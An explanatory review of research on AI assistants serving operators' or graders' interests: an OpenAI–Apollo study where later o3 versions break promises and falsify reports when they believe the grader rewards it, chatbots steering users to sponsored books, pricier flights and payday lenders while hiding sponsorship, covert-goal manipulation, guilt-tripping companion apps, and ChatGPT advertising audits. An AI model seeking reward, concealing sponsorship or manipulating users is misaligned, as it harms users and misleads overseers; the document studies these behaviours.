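A model trained for approval might learn only a few tricks, such as praising a bad plan, or it might learn a more general strategy of working out what earns a reward and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this general strategy in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception.

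The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. The documents taught one copy that its grader, the automated system that scores its work, rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They taught the other copy the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then do a coding task that it could complete only by using that tool.

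An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The gap widened similarly in a test that involved falsifying reports. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's preference more often on trivial matters such as the style of quotation marks, though the trend was weak or uncertain in some tests. Behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

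This study goes beyond what incentive theory predicts. The diagrams show which behaviour earns a reward, while this result suggests that a model can learn to care about the reward's source and change its behaviour when its beliefs about that source change. If a chatbot were rewarded for its users' approval, such a model might look for whatever each user would approve of, though Højmark and colleagues did not test that. Most of their evidence comes from coding tasks, and they warn that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. They also note that such a model may behave well in a pre-launch safety test because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour there.

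## Experiments on assistants that serve someone else's goal

A company can usually get a model to sell its products by adding an instruction to the system prompt, without retraining the model. Several research teams have written such instructions themselves, as an operator would, and measured how people or models responded. Their experiments show that an assistant's behavior depends heavily on who writes its instructions and whether anyone checks them.

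### Selling books by search and by chat

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Without telling participants, the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to one of four versions of a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

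| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

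Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Putting sponsored books first barely raised that rate, and the difference between search and chat was not statistically significant. Instructing the models to persuade added a further 34.4 percentage points. The five models did not differ significantly, so a shop would probably have got a similar result from any of them.

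A shopping chatbot is therefore little more of a threat than a search page until its operator tells it to persuade. If OpenAI keeps its promise that adverts won't influence ChatGPT's answers, its adverts should work more like the second version in the table than the third. But customers would struggle to tell if a company broke such a promise, because the two versions differ only in instructions that customers never see.

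Salvi and colleagues also classified the models' tactics. Models instructed to persuade strongly praised nearly every sponsored book and wrote, on average, 67 more words about it than about the alternatives. But the tactics most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book made the alternatives look worse, by adding caveats or describing them flatly. For example, someone who wants a thriller might hear that the sponsored one is impossible to put down and that another is "a little slow in the middle", which may be true. False claims were rare, so a company that checked its chatbot only for falsehoods would find little wrong. Because the models chose their own tactics, these associations don't prove which tactic changed people's minds.

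This steering caused process harm, but probably little outcome harm. The sponsored books were a random selection from the closest matches to each request, so they should have suited readers about as well as the others. Participants could also swap their book for $1, and between 61 and 70 per cent did so, with no significant difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues take the lack of difference as a sign that the persuasion produced genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, which may instead mean that few of them cared much which book they got.

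The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion versions and by 3.2 points in the chat without persuasion. In the search version it fell by only 1.2 points, which was not significant. People seem to resent sponsorship more in a conversation than on a results page, as Anthropic argued when explaining why Claude has no adverts.

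### When the sponsored option costs twice as much

Recommending a sponsored flight at twice the normal price is a clearer case of harm. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a booking site. The system prompt included a request, but not a requirement, to favour airlines that paid the site commission. An invented customer then asked for a recommendation. The model could choose between two similar flights, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700.

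This was the first of seven conflicts between company and customer that Wu and colleagues identified. They drew on the rules of the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, and on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are truthful, informative, relevant and clear. An assistant serving a sponsor can violate each of these four principles.

| What the assistant might do for the sponsor | Result |
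|---|---|
| Recommend the dearer sponsored flight | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| Interrupt a customer who has already chosen another airline | Every model did so sometimes, GPT-5.1 in 88% of cases |
| Describe the sponsored flight more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast usually did, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never |
| Hide the sponsorship | 65% on average |
| Hide an unfavourable price | 21% on average, mostly weaker models |
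| Promote a paid study service after solving a maths problem | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, GPT-5.1 never |
| Suggest a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | Nine of ten models, at least 60% of the time |

The rates for favourable descriptions and for hiding information cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in those replies. As in the bookshop experiment, the models misled people mainly through emphasis and omission.

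No model was the safest in every test. Among the leading models, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight least often, in 28 per cent of cases compared with 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. It also almost never suggested the lender. Yet when it mentioned a sponsored flight to a customer who had chosen another, it concealed the sponsorship 98 per cent of the time. A company that tested only the model's recommendations would miss this concealment.

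The models' ordinary promotions are partly defensible, because a booking site may promote its partners, as a travel agent does, and a model that ignored its operator's instructions would be useless to a business. This defence is weaker for the payday loans, because the prompt told models to promote the lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude's refusals also show that a model can follow such a prompt without recommending the loan.

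### A commission the model never receives

Wu and colleagues also varied the customer's wealth and the commission, to see which affected the recommendation more. They modelled the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation, a number that rises as the recommendation becomes more likely, as

*α* + *β*(*p* − *P*)/*w* + *γrP*

Here *P* is the price of the sponsored flight, *p* the price of the other, *w* the customer's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight is *α*, its sensitivity to the customer's loss is *β*, and its sensitivity to the company's gain is *γ*. Suppose the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the other costs $600. The extra $750 is half the wealth of a customer with $1,500 but only 0.5 per cent of the wealth of one with $150,000. At a 10 per cent commission, the company earns $135 from either customer.

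Most models responded to the customer's wealth, and less consistently to the commission. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, found the same pattern when repeating this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 79 points, while raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed them by at most 7 points. This makes sense because the commission goes to the company, not the model. In these experiments, the company's incentive affected the customer only through the instruction given to the model.

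Models took some account of the customer's budget, but when a customer could afford only the cheaper flight, they still recommended the more expensive one 21 per cent of the time on average. Wu and colleagues also question whether an assistant should treat people differently according to how rich they seem. When models had to infer wealth from details such as the customer's job, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64 per cent of well-off customers and 49 per cent of poorer ones.

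Instructing a model to put customers first does not reliably protect them. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally became more likely to recommend it, often doing so in over 90 per cent of cases. In Maier and colleagues' version of this test, GPT-4o given a similar instruction still recommended the worse deal in 26 per cent of cases, down from 45 per cent.

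### What the replication adds

Maier and colleagues reran the main experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten models that anyone can download. The ten downloadable models recommended the more expensive flight 47 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 17 to 81 per cent. They mentioned payday lending in 958 of 1,000 replies to a customer in financial distress, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of their replies.

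The last two figures come from a search for keywords, including "payday loan", so a reply that warned against such loans would also count as promotion. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies by hand and estimated the resulting error at below 2 per cent. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, since the true error rate could be nearly 10 per cent even if the sample contained no errors. The rate of promotion would still be very high with an error of that size.

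The replication also showed how much such measurements depend on the test setup. In both studies, another AI model judged whether each reply recommended the sponsored flight. Maier and colleagues first measured a rate of 4.7 per cent, though the original paper had led them to expect about 65. Their judge model had used up its allowed output on hidden reasoning before it gave an answer, so the program recorded its verdicts as unclear. Even after they fixed this, the rate for the same replies was 47, 65 or 71 per cent, depending on which of three judge models they used. Anyone who wants to check a company's claim that its assistant is fair would therefore need the company's test code as well as its results.

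Results also go out of date, and a clean result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. Maier and colleagues found a lower rate for GPT-4o than the original study had, and suspect that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name.

### Hidden goals, with and without manipulative tactics

In the experiments described so far, the operator had an ordinary commercial aim. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested assistants that tried to lead people to bad decisions. Their 233 participants discussed three invented problems with GPT-4o. Some chose a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, while others decided how to handle a personal problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap gadget with hidden subscription fees or, for the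 quarrel, blaming oneself for everything.

One group of participants used a neutral assistant. A second group used an assistant with a hidden goal. It would earn 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third group used the same assistant, which was also given a list of manipulative tactics from psychology. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

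In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61 per cent of cases with the hidden-goal assistant, 60 per cent when it also had the list of tactics, and 28 per cent with the neutral assistant. (The paper's abstract instead gives 62 per cent for the hidden-goal assistant and 36 per cent for the neutral one.) In the emotional problems, the rate was 42 per cent with either manipulative assistant and 13 per cent with the neutral one. Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the emotional problems, fewer than one in ten mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

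Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm, even without expert tactics. That is plausible, but their simpler assistant was also given each participant's personality traits and told to consider the weaknesses that went with them. An assistant with an ordinary sales instruction might have caused less harm.

The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues test the idea more cleanly, because they compared a model given only a covert goal with one given a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The model with only the goal was also told not to deceive anyone or invent information. The researchers measured propensity to manipulate by counting the replies that contained at least one of eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

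In the public policy conversations, the only ones where the researchers counted tactics, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when given only the covert goal. But the instructed model was not significantly better at changing policy beliefs or getting people to sign a petition. The extra tactics did help on some measures in finance and health, such as getting people to reverse their view of a food supplement.

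Part of the explanation may be that some tactics backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to their fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other people or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when people were already resisting. Still, an operator can't assume that a more manipulative assistant will sell more. For a reviewer, it is more worrying that banning manipulative instructions isn't enough, because a covert goal alone can have much the same effect.

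Akbulut and colleagues also found that success in one subject did not predict success in another. The model had its largest effects in finance, where participants divided a sum between a safe and a risky fund, and its smallest in health. When given only the covert goal, it was worse than the control group's information cards at strengthening people's existing preference for a supplement. The subjects are not fully comparable, however, because the health cards presented their arguments as reviews by ordinary users and were unusually persuasive.

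Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or payment in the policy and health studies, though their existing beliefs strengthened less. These comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give up a bonus, regardless of who asks them. Even so, a company that tests its assistant only on Americans has little basis for assuming it will affect Indians the same way.

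### Political persuasion and its cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues, whose reward training made chatbots more persuasive and less accurate, also tested how persuasive an operator can make a chatbot with instructions alone. Of the eight persuasion strategies they compared, supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use, deep canvassing and reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the bare instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

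The most persuasive models became less reliable when they had to produce more facts. When instructed to supply evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78 per cent were accurate. Many operators would probably approve an instruction to use facts without examining it closely, because it sounds like a safeguard.

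Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such a chatbot would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average chatbot they tested. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot made 5.6, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

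Developers can make a model more persuasive without anyone asking for it. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's further training, whose details are secret. Around the same time, OpenAI released GG, the sycophantic version of ChatGPT that it later restored. GG may be the same model as the March version of GPT-4o, though the study did not measure sycophancy.

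Having the leading developers refuse political work would not be enough either. A small open model improved from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, when a reward model chose its replies. A campaign could run such a model on its own computers, where no developer could stop it.

### What the experiments can and cannot isolate

These studies are better evidence of cause and effect than leaked memos and lawsuits, because the researchers randomly assigned people to assistants. Book buyers whose chatbot had instructions to persuade differed only by chance from those whose chatbot did not, so the instructions must have caused most of the difference in what they chose.

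| Study | People tested | What they stood to lose | Length of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 2,012 | A book they might have liked better | One shopping session |
| Wu and colleagues | None | Nothing, as the customers were invented | A single request |
| Sabour and colleagues | 233 | Nothing, as the choices were hypothetical | At least ten turns per problem |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 | Part of a small bonus | At least five exchanges |
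| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | No money, but perhaps an accurate opinion | Nine minutes on average |

Wu and colleagues showed that models will recommend an option that costs the customer hundreds of dollars, but no real customer decided whether to take the advice. Salvi and colleagues studied real customers, but the sponsored books in their experiment were no worse than the rest. None of the five studies combined real people, large sums of money and an option that was plainly bad for the people choosing.

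The short sessions may understate the influence of an assistant that someone has trusted for months. Sabour and colleagues also had good reason to exclude people with mental or physical health conditions, but some of those people might have been the easiest to harm. The results could also overstate the influence, because paid participants are attentive, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long, fact-filled political argument with a chatbot. The effect also faded, with 36 to 42 per cent of the original change in opinion remaining in their follow-up a month later.

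The larger limitation is that the researchers wrote the assistants' instructions themselves. The experiments can therefore show what happens when an operator tells an assistant to push a product, but not how many operators do so.

### Labels, user prompts and live warnings

The bookshop experiment tested disclosure as a remedy. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are also consistent with a larger fall of about 12 points, but even that would leave nearly half of customers choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is less certain because the researchers tested the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, not at the same time.

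Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't apply it to what the chatbot said. This seems right, because the label marks only the product, so the rest of the conversation still looks like neutral advice. A reader may know that one thriller is sponsored and still not realise that the chatbot's lukewarm description of a rival is part of the same advert. Some models also presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

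An operator can also instruct an assistant to hide its persuasion. Such instructions reduced the sponsor's sales by about a third, but only 14.6 per cent of customers then reported noticing any bias. A company worried about its reputation might consider that trade-off worthwhile. Salvi and colleagues propose remedies that don't rely on customers noticing the bias, such as separating recommendations from commercial goals and having independent auditors inspect system prompts.

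Maier and colleagues also tested what users can do for themselves by adding short requests to the customer's message in the flight experiment and counting how often each model still recommended the more expensive flight.

| What the customer added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
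| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Maier and colleagues credit the table and call for schools to teach such habits. But the most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. The customer had in effect already made the decision. This works for flights, where the choice depends mostly on price, but no such rule can choose a novel or tell someone how to treat a friend. The operator's instruction was also mild, and the model might have followed a firmer one despite the customer's request. As Maier and colleagues acknowledge, a person desperate enough to consider a payday loan is in no position to shop around.

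A more ambitious defence is to explain the manipulation to users as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat window that warns users after the chatbot's third reply, then tags each message that contains a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a tagged message highlights the relevant phrase and shows how it may influence the reader and what hidden goal it may serve.

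An experiment tested warnings on 488 people who sought advice on subjects such as managing money from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Participants who saw no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less, for those who did. The warnings also made participants trust the chatbot's intentions much less, although their willingness to act on its advice fell by less.

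About 40 per cent of users' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives. Users much more often disputed a claim or explained that the advice didn't suit them. The warnings seem to have worked mainly by changing how users interpreted the replies.

Some of the effect may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see, since the window displayed an explicit warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Smith and colleagues also tested only a manipulative chatbot, so they couldn't tell whether false alarms would put people off honest advice.

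The main obstacle to using such a tool is that it relied on the chatbot's own plan instead of detecting manipulation from the conversation. The chatbot had to plan its tactic and goal before each reply, and the window displayed that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. In a real product, the operator would control any such plan, and an operator with a hidden goal has no reason to reveal it.

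## Observing deployed chatbots, companion apps and adverts

Outsiders can open an account, talk to a company's chatbot and record what it does, though they can't read the instructions the company gives it. This lets them check whether behaviour seen in experiments also occurs in products people use. Companies can see more because they hold the logs of real conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published studies based on their own logs.

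### When users say goodbye

Several real chatbots behave much like the hypothetical one that begged Ruth to stay up. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, analysed how chatbots on six popular companion apps replied to 1,200 user farewells. In five of the apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.AI, the chatbot sometimes used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. Some replies appealed to guilt, including the one quoted in the title of the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Others played on the fear of missing out, for example by mentioning a selfie the chatbot had just taken and asking whether the user wanted to see it.

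The Gazette reports such tactics in more than 37 per cent of goodbyes. Tangermann's *Dark Pattern Trap* gives 43 per cent, the figure in an earlier version of the paper. Across five of the apps, the rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used the tactics. With about 200 farewells per app, a true rate of up to 1.5 per cent could have produced none, but even that would be far below the rates on the other five.

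So a companion chatbot doesn't have to try to keep users from leaving, and a company that sells one can choose how it says goodbye. The comparison doesn't show how this behavior began in the other apps. A company might have asked for it in the system prompt, trained the model on ratings as Ruth's company did, or never checked the goodbyes of a model that had learned them from fiction. Flourish also serves a different purpose from the other apps, so its record doesn't show that they could change their goodbyes without losing money.

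De Freitas and colleagues then tested these tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. People who received a manipulative reply to their goodbye stayed longer and wrote more, and in some cases their engagement after the goodbye was 14 times as high as that of people who received a plain goodbye. The multiple is so large partly because people who get a plain goodbye do very little afterwards, so a few extra messages are enough to produce it.

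Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept people talking. A product team that measured only session length would have counted an annoyed user as a success. But needy and coercive replies also made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, which gives a company that cares about its reputation some reason to stop such replies. It has less reason to stop the teasing about a selfie, which also prolongs the conversation but offends fewer people.

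### Heavy use and loneliness

Studying a single farewell reveals little about how months of conversation affect someone. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT's emotional effects. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, researchers used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most people's conversations contained little emotional content, and a small group accounted for much of it. Very heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence.

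The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, was a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. In every group, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people.

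This does not settle whether heavy use makes people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk, and those who were already unhappy may have talked more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison with people who went without it. The researchers did assign the voice and the topic at random, so the trial could test their effects, which were mixed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but also tended to leave them less dependent.

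A better test would give a random half of heavy users a reason to cut down, such as a daily limit, and compare the two halves some months later. OpenAI is well placed to run one, since it already tests different versions of ChatGPT on different users. The link between loneliness and heavy use matters even if loneliness causes heavy use and not the reverse, because the people who spend the most time with a chatbot, and so meet its faults most often, would also be the people with the fewest friends to notice that something is wrong.

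### What companies find in their own logs

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people.

Anthropic studied a broader kind of harm in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026), which used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. For instance, Claude might confirm a user's delusion, or write a complete message confronting the user's partner, which the user sends unchanged. The classifier found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. At 10 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 7,700 such conversations.

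Users rated these conversations higher than ordinary ones. When there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's judgement, for example by sending the message, ratings fell below the usual level and some users expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings. This is the strongest evidence from real use for Williams and colleagues' finding, from simulated users, that approval doesn't reliably show whether an answer did any good. It also fits the fact that collecting ratings later, as in *RLHS*, helps only once users recognise the harm.

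Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, because a log seldom records what a user did next. They also used one of Anthropic's models to assess conversations with another, and outsiders cannot repeat the work without access to those conversations. Still, Anthropic published results unfavourable to its product, including a rise in potentially harmful conversations over the preceding year, which makes the study more credible than if it had reported no problems.

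### What OpenAI promised about adverts

Companion apps profit from keeping people talking, whereas adverts give a company a reason to influence what people buy. OpenAI began showing adverts on 9 February 2026 to adults in the United States on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid tiers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI repeated its promise that adverts would not influence answers. It also said that each advert would be labelled and kept separate from the answer, and that advertisers would never see anyone's conversations. During the test, OpenAI said, no advert would appear near sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health or politics. Free users could turn adverts off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

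OpenAI keeps conversations from advertisers but uses them to choose adverts. It matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, and also uses past chats and the adverts a person has responded to before. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that, by October, a language model was inferring a user's intentions across several turns of conversation and running the auction for the advertising space. Advertisers can pay by the view or by the click. When they pay by the click, OpenAI earns nothing from adverts that nobody clicks.

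Other companies separate adverts from answers in different ways. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their published rules. Google allows adverts inside its AI-written search summaries in some countries, as well as above and below them. Microsoft puts adverts below Copilot's answer but adds an "ad voice", a passage explaining how the advert relates to the conversation. A reader could easily mistake that explanation for more advice.

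By August, OpenAI had relaxed its rule on sensitive subjects to allow some health and finance adverts, and had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). It had promised the restriction only for the test and had said it would expand as its safeguards matured, so it did not strictly break a promise. But users who read the announcement in February and took it as settled policy were mistaken within six months.

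### Who sees the adverts, and where

In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss a study they ran with Ro Encarnación to find out who gets adverts. In what they call a sock puppet audit, the four researchers created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and races, held more than 127,000 conversations, and recorded what each account saw. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they collected 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers, or about one for every 35 conversations.

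Accounts representing poorer people saw more adverts. For each extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an advert fell by about 2 per cent, so a $50,000 difference more than halved the odds. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but had too few accounts to rule one out. They also could not tell whether the income gap came from advertisers' targeting, OpenAI's system or differences in what the accounts talked about. The gap may well be wider in ordinary use, because people who can afford a more expensive subscription can avoid adverts altogether.

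People who ask about things to buy see adverts much more often. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports that SE Ranking, which sells tools for getting websites noticed by search engines, tested 50,000 prompts in 20 categories. ChatGPT showed adverts on 26 per cent of commercial prompts and 29 per cent of those about healthcare, according to SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search, showed them on under 3 per cent of the same healthcare prompts. OpenAI and Google have therefore made very different choices about where to show adverts. But asking where to buy something for your health is less sensitive than describing your symptoms, so these figures do not prove that OpenAI puts adverts beside people's medical worries.

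About one advert in seven was unrelated to the prompt. In one example from Search Engine Land, someone who asked about dating apps saw an advert for a clothing shop. More than half the adverts were off topic in the relationships category and the news and politics category. Advertisers describe in ordinary words the conversations they want to appear in, but cannot see where their adverts appeared. This protects users' privacy, but it also means an advertiser would not know if its payday loan advert had appeared beside a desperate message.

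### Whether adverts change the answers

So far no audit has found adverts changing ChatGPT's answers. The sock puppet audit found the adverts clearly separate from the text, as OpenAI had promised. In the laboratory, by contrast, chatbots readily worked a sponsor's interest into their advice. Most of the models Wu and colleagues tested recommended the more expensive sponsored flight, but the researchers had told the models to favour the sponsor. Nothing in the audits suggests that OpenAI has given ChatGPT such an instruction.

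The audits are a weak test of the promise, though, because they check where an advert sits on the screen rather than whether the answer above it is impartial. SE Ranking came closer by checking the sources that ChatGPT cited in its answers, and in 96 per cent of cases the advertiser was not among them. But an answer can favour a company without citing its website, and the experiments with sponsored books suggest that the most effective way to steer users is to praise rival products only faintly. The remaining 4 per cent of cases do not prove that advertising influenced the answer, since a well-known shop may both advertise and deserve a mention.

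A proper test would compare answers to the same questions before and after a company started advertising, or in countries with and without adverts. One study, by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, has used the second method, but it analysed nearly 10 billion visits to 1,898 online shops rather than chatbot answers. The study used the timing of OpenAI's launches, as Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. Adverts reached the United States in February, Australia, Canada and New Zealand in April, and Britain in June. They reached the European Union two days after the data ended, so the EU could serve as a comparison group.

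After adverts arrived, ChatGPT sent shops 6 to 8 per cent fewer visitors through its unpaid recommendations than the comparison would predict. ChatGPT may have started recommending shops less often, or its answers may have stayed the same while some people clicked the advert instead or stopped asking it what to buy. The visitors who still came were as likely to buy something as before. It would help to know whether unpaid visits fell less at shops that bought adverts than at shops that didn't, because favouritism would produce that pattern.

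Even a good comparison of answers might miss a small bias in a model's training. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* points out that users can't see the training data or the fine-tuning, so they can't tell whether someone has tilted the answers slightly towards a product. OpenAI's promise may still be true, but users have to take the company's word for the part that matters most to them.

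### Adverts addressed to AI agents

Some adverts enter the text a model uses to write its answer. When an AI agent shops or searches for someone, it often calls outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. For example, a flight-search tool returns a list of flights, and the agent recommends one. The tool's owner can put a paid item in that list, and the user sees only what the agent writes about the list, not the list itself.

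In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 public server addresses. Servers at 101,363 of these answered and listed what they offered, and the researchers sent questions to those they could query safely. Of the servers that answered, 579 (0.57 per cent) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of these returned adverts in their replies. Adverts were rarer in the tools that people install on their own computers. These are minimum figures, because the researchers could not test servers that require a login. They also don't measure how many people use each tool, and one popular shopping tool could matter more than hundreds of unused ones.

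The adverts' appearance is more troubling than their number. Of the 6,499 adverts the researchers examined, 9.3 per cent carried an explicit label such as "sponsored". About 42 per cent gave no sign of being adverts, and 65 per cent of the links hid their destination. The adverts shown depended on the question, and changed sharply when a user went from wanting to learn about something to wanting to buy it. Each tool labelled its adverts the same way whatever the user asked.

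Most of these adverts were affiliate links, which earn the tool's owner a commission if the user buys. The owner may have added such a link to a product that would have been listed anyway. The advice is then no worse, although the user doesn't know who profits from it. Only 197 adverts, on nine servers, were items that the owner was paid to add.

Tool owners also have a reason to leave labels off. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which agents were less likely to choose an item marked "sponsored", so an honest owner loses sales to a less honest one. Although 173 advertising networks now target AI agents, tool owners inserted the adverts themselves on about half of the servers that returned any. A rule binding only the networks would miss many adverts. Pouryousef and colleagues would build the label into MCP, so that the user's app could display it even if the agent left it out.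 This would still rely on tool owners to declare their adverts truthfully.

Their measurements end at the tool's reply. Nobody has yet established how often an agent passes the paid item on to its user, or whether the agent keeps the label when it does.

### Low returns, and the pressure they create

Maier and colleagues note that ChatGPT's advertising business was reportedly earning at a rate of $100 million a year within six weeks. But the adverts seem to bring little benefit to the companies that buy them, based on the results of Kaiser and Schulze's study reported in Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026).

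| | ChatGPT adverts | Google search adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended in a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |
| Revenue per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |
| Revenue per dollar spent on adverts | $0.52 | $3.40 |

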